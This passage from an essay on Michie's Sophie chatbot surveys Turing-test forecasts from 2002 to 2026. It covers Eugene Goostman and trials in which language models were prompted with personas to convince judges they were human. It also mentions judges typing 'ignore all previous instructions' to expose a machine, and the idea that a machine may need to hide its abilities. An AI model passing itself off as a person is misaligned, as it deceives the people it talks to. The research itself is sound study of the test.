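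| Human | 1.9 |
| Amusing | 1.1 |

The students thought Sophie bright and friendly but not especially human, and they did not find it funny. The first two ratings were noticeably higher than the last two. Michie wanted an agent that people would be comfortable with, so the friendliness score is encouraging. The humanness score, just under the middle of the scale, is much less encouraging for a paper about the imitation game.

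The smaller differences mean very little. If each average comes from seven whole-number ratings, the totals were 24, 23, 13 and 8 out of a possible 28. One student rating a quality one point higher or lower would have changed its average by 0.14, which is the difference between "intelligent" and "friendly".

The meaning of the 1.9 rating for "human" is also unclear. A student might give a program 2 out of 4 because it seemed surprisingly human for a machine, or because the student was unsure whether it was a machine. To distinguish these reasons, an experimenter would need to have the same students rate a real person and an older program such as ELIZA, without telling them which was which.

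Michie also reports that an assistant who tried Sophie with and without small talk found it exciting with small talk and boring without it. This is the most direct evidence in the manuscript for Michie's central claim that people need chat to enjoy dealing with a machine, but it comes from one person. Someone else might have found the chat a distraction from the exhibition. The order of the two versions, or knowing what Michie hoped to hear, could also have influenced the assistant's opinion.

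A better trial would not have been hard to run. Sophie already had separate modes, so the museum could have switched off chat mode for a random half of its visitors and compared how long the two groups stayed and how much they remembered about the exhibits. With a few hundred visitors, Michie would have found out whether small talk helped ordinary users, and whether it helped them learn anything.

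### What museum visitors did

The museum installation let the public try Sophie, with discouraging results. The program opened with "Ready?", and most visitors quit at that point. Many of those who went on were children trying to make it say odd things, and many of the male users were abusive.

The early departures are hard to interpret. People who left at "Ready?" had not yet heard any small talk, so it cannot have bored them or won them over. They may have disliked the greeting or the prospect of typing, or they may have pressed a key in passing without meaning to talk to anyone. Whatever the reason, the visitors who stayed were not a fair sample of the museum's public, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the average person would have got on with Sophie.

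Michie's account of chat assumes two people who both want the conversation to go well, but many of the museum's users were looking for the program's limits or insulting it. A pattern-matching script is at its weakest with such users, because a child who types nonsense will quickly find input that no rule covers. By about 2005, Michie said that an improved version could sustain a conversation for ten minutes or so if the user was not "too tricky or adversarial". Few museums can count on that, and the interrogator in Turing's game is supposed to be tricky.

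The children came closer than the psychology students to acting as interrogators. But they had no human player to compare with Sophie and did not have to give a verdict, so their attempts could not produce a score.

### The game that Sophie did not play

The second referee had suggested two ways to make the paper solid enough for a journal. Michie could explain how the program organised its dialogue, or he could report the statistical results of experiments, ideally compared with Turing's 70 per cent. The manuscript contains a fair amount on how the dialogue was organised. It also reports the pilot and the observations from the museum, but no imitation game played with Sophie.

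Michie presented the work as a return to the imitation game, and he expected that developers might tune chatbots like Sophie to meet Turing's forecast. He therefore needed at least a rough idea of how far Sophie was from meeting it. There is still a reasonable case for leaving the game out of the trials. Michie and Sammut built Sophie as a guide, and a guide can be useful to visitors who know that it is a machine. Friendliness and the length of a visit are better measures of that job than success at deception.

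The pilot could have supplied one if Hayes-Michie had added human volunteers and asked the students to say which partner was the person. Its chats were already long enough, at two minutes more than Turing's. But it would still have been too small to show whether Sophie met Turing's forecast. If Sophie had won 4 games out of 14, its win rate would have been 29 per cent, almost exactly what the forecast requires. The 95 per cent confidence interval would have run from about 8 to 58 per cent, so Sophie might hardly ever have fooled anyone, or judges might have been unable to tell it from a person. About 80 games, each with a different judge, would have narrowed the margin of error to roughly ten percentage points either way.

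## What became of the forecasts, 2002 to 2026

Sophie did not get far beyond the Sydney trials. By about 2005 the program showed a photograph of its supposed face, with its replies as text underneath. Michie and his co-workers Richard Wheeler and David Mason planned to install the latest version "in a suitable venue" early in 2006, but no account of this seems to have appeared. Michie was still writing a series of articles about Sophie when he died in a car crash in July 2007.

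The software and the research continued, with less emphasis on small talk. The company Convagent had Infochat, which later researchers described as a goal-oriented system for particular problems, unlike chatbots that only converse. The company's fate is unclear. At the University of New South Wales (UNSW), research on conversational agents became part of a project to build a "Smart Personal Assistant". According to UNSW's *User Interfaces*, the assistant was to follow its user around a networked environment, and the conversational agent would let the user talk to the assistant.

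### Scripted chatbots and the weak form

Michie thought developers might tune the chatbots of 2001 to win 30 per cent of their five-minute games, as Turing had forecast. Hobbyists and small companies kept trying for nearly two decades, mostly at the Loebner Prize. The contest gave a bronze award each year to the most human-like entrant. It also offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges, but no program ever won the silver.

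In its later years, the Loebner Prize came closest to Turing's figure in 2008, when a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges, or 25 per cent, in five-minute games against human volunteers. One more judge would have taken it past Turing's 30 per cent. From 2010 the judges had 25 minutes, so the contests no longer tested the forecast as Turing had stated it. In 2019 the organisers dropped the human competitors and let the public talk to entrants they knew were programs, and the prize then lapsed.

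The chatbot Eugene Goostman is a better test of Michie's forecast, because three programmers in Saint Petersburg began it in 2001, the year of his paper. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa. In 2012 it convinced 29 per cent of the judges at a contest at Bletchley Park that it was human, and in June 2014 it convinced 33 per cent at the Royal Society in London. Kevin Warwick, one of the organisers, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

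Warwick and Shah (2016) describe the London event in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*. Thirty judges each played five games. In each game, the judge typed to a hidden person and a hidden program side by side for exactly five minutes, then marked each as human, machine or "unsure". Five programs took part, so each played 30 games. The organisers wanted to know whether any program could cause a wrong identification more than 30 per cent of the time.

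Goostman's 33 per cent represents ten successes in thirty games. With one fewer success, it would have scored exactly 30 per cent and missed the organisers' mark. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 51 per cent, so the result does not show that an average interrogator would do as badly as these judges. The "unsure" option adds some doubt too, because nobody knows how the undecided judges would have voted if forced to choose.

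The boy's age and nationality gave the program an excuse for poor English and patchy knowledge. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4" and then asked about his job. The organisers had also told the judges that the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers, which made the character more believable. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026) that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for his criterion. They are right about the criterion, but Michie's forecast concerned the prediction.

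Goostman, a program of the kind Michie had in mind, reached 30 per cent thirteen years after his paper. This was a narrow and rather unsatisfying success for Michie, because it came in a single small trial and the program's character was chosen to lower the judges' expectations.

### Language models play the game

Large language models later met the forecast comfortably. They learn to produce language from statistical patterns in a vast quantity of text, and then from feedback. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used a two-party version of the test, in which each judge talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA 22 per cent of the time. They correctly identified real people more than 54 per cent of the time.

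Turing's three-party test is harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports 1,023 such games, with results first released in March 2025. The interrogators were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each game lasted up to five minutes and was played on a split screen. Some models received only the rules, some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

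The table gives each machine's win rate (the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the person) and the results of three later or longer trials.

| Trial | Machine | Time limit | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| | LLaMA-3.1-405B, with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| | LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 5 minutes | 123 | 38% |
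| | GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| | GPT-4o, no persona | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% |
| Jones and Bergen, longer games | GPT-5, with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| | LLaMA-3.1-405B, with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, with persona | None | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, with persona | None | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |

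With a persona, GPT-4.5 won far more than the 30 per cent of games that Turing had forecast, and interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real people it played against. Without a persona it still won more than 30 per cent overall, but only 28 per cent with the undergraduates. Turing's prediction for the weak form came true about 25 years late. This doesn't confirm Michie's forecast about tuning, because these models were not the chatbots of 2001 with better scripts.

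ELIZA's 23 per cent makes it harder to treat 30 per cent as a serious standard, especially since GPT-4o, a vastly more capable program, did no better without a persona. On Michie's arithmetic, ELIZA's score would mean that 54 per cent of interrogators detected the program and the rest guessed. But some interrogators gave reasons that show they weren't guessing. One chose ELIZA for being sarcastic, and another did not think an AI would be so rude. They expected an AI to be helpful and polite, and a program from 1966 didn't fit that expectation. Few judges in 2001 could have had the same expectation, so the same program might have scored differently then.

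### Profiles, small talk and French's objection

Michie said that a conversational agent needs a profile and a consistent personality. Adding a persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent, which strongly supports his view. But the persona changed the model's style as well as its life story, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A profile is also not enough by itself. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university in New Zealand and to stick to the name and personality it chose, but interrogators identified it as the machine in 36 of 37 games.

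Michie was also right about what people would discuss. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games, asking about jobs or what the other party had done that day, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they mentioned style of language most often.

The interrogators who identified the machine most accurately typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions instead of chatting. Both tactics were rare, and Jones and Bergen caution that the people who used them may have been better judges to begin with. Still, the children at the museum who tried to make Sophie say odd things were using a sensible approach.

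The results count against French's objection that a machine would need to have lived a human life to pass. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at telling machines from people, probably because people have written so much about falling in love or feeling the wind on their faces. This agrees with Turney's early finding that text carries traces of bodily experience. The interrogators did not use French's own polling method, which would be a harder test.

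### Does more time expose the machine?

Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit, which Turing's description of the game does not include, may explain earlier successes. Their interrogators took as long as they liked, typically about 12 minutes, and only one misidentified GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers also ran Turing's original parlour game, which almost nobody does. Interrogators picked out the woman in 16 of 37 games, which is consistent with guessing. On Copeland's reading, the man's success is the standard for the machine's, so a machine would have to win about half its games, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of that.

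The missing time limit is a less certain explanation for the difference. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model than GPT-4.5, and it had conflicting instructions to use formal language and to make frequent grammatical errors. Within the trial, the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy, but there was only one mistake to analyse in the computer games, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

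Jones and Bergen's longer games allow a cleaner comparison, because LLaMA used the same persona prompt at both lengths. Among Prolific users, its win rate fell from 65 per cent in five-minute games to 56 per cent in fifteen-minute games. The drop could be due to chance, and interrogators in the longer games still did no better than random guessing. ELIZA did worse in the longer games.

Segersven and Henttonen removed the time limit in a Finnish-language trial in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle, since it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English, but 17 judges identified it correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but every participant was judge and respondent at once, and the median judge asked only five questions. With so few judges, their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

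The Finnish judges often took slang and missing commas as signs of a human, and when they relied on language in this way they were wrong more often than right. ChatGPT 5.2 had written its own persona after reading the instructions for human players, and the researchers added only a rule about the length of its answers. A year earlier, GPT-4.5 had needed people to tell it how to seem human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models may be worse at working out how to appear human than at doing it. ChatGPT 5.2's performance suggests that this gap is closing.

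No large trial seems to have used AI experts as interrogators yet. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing wanted judges who were not experts. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators who said they knew a lot about language models were not consistently more accurate, but using a chatbot often is very different from studying how one fails. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups where everyone was both judge and respondent. Participants still sometimes took models for humans.

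A machine that can pass as human may still fail to pass as a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the Personal Imitation Game, in which the interrogator knows the person the machine is imitating. Their system imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that researcher's messages. In 7 of 10 rounds, interrogators preferred the system to friends attempting the same impersonation, but in 13 of 20 they preferred the real researcher to the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also barred interrogators from asking about things that only they and the researcher would know, which is the obvious way to catch an impostor.

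### Rules, teaching and commercial uses

Michie expected a convincing agent to need many thousands of hand-written rules for chat. Nobody has shown that he was wrong about scripted agents, and Goostman's evasions suggest that a script leaves much uncovered. But he did not foresee that developers could avoid writing the rules. Language models learned the habits of conversation along with the everyday knowledge that he wanted his "intelligent editors" to help collect.

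Michie's forecast that stock responses could simulate discussion has fared worse. Current models can discuss almost any subject, as he wanted, but they compose each reply from the conversation so far instead of retrieving a finished one. His broader hunch, that association could sustain a conversation without hand-written grammar or logic, looks much more accurate, although the associations these models use are far finer than any a scriptwriter could enter.

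The forecast that lay users would teach machines has come half true. Anyone can now instruct a model in ordinary English. The few sentences of the persona prompt, for example, changed how the model behaved throughout a conversation. Users can also teach by example, as in Wellyanto and colleagues' system, which searched the researcher's old messages for material to guide its replies. But the underlying model learned nothing lasting in either case. The system had to supply the instructions and messages again each time, whereas Turing's child machine was supposed to build each lesson on the ones before.

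The order of events also counts against Michie's plan, in which small talk came before teaching. Language models first acquired much of their knowledge from text that nobody had written to teach them, and became pleasant to talk to afterwards, though small talk may well make people more willing to use them.

Michie's list of commercial uses is his most successful forecast, at least as a list of what was possible. A general-purpose chatbot can now advise a shopper, practise English with an immigrant, tutor a student or keep a lonely person company, without a separate script for each. Use is common in some places. Of the 66 people who registered for the Finnish trial in 2026, 55 said they used language models, 12 of them daily. They were volunteers for a study of AI in a country that has adopted it quickly, so the figure is weak evidence about use elsewhere. The popularity of chatbots also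 doesn't show that small talk is the cause, as Michie would have expected it to be.

### The strong form

No trial so far has used the strong form of the test, in which a determined interrogator may ask any question. The forecast for that form is not due until after 2050, and it remains hard to judge because Newman and Turing never fixed the rules.

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules they agreed on, under which the winner's chosen charity receives the proceeds. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000 and reports that Kurzweil found Goostman lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

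The bet runs until the end of 2029. In response to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent. Their median date for a machine to pass a long test with informed, adversarial judges was May 2029. If they are right, a machine will pass the strong form of the test, or something close to it, more than twenty years before Turing's earliest date, and Michie's claim that AI was half-way along a 100-year track will have been too cautious.

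The obstacle to passing Turing's test has changed since 1952. Newman and Turing had in mind a machine with too little knowledge, but AI systems now prove major theorems, and an interrogator can catch one because it shows too much. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from people who picked the human because that player didn't know something any AI should know. A machine can easily refuse to prove a theorem, but over several hours of questions on every subject it would have to match what an ordinary person of its supposed age and education would know, half-remember or get wrong, without a slip. Michie's distinction between human-level and human-type intelligence fits this problem well, since a machine may now have to conceal its human-level intelligence to display the human type.
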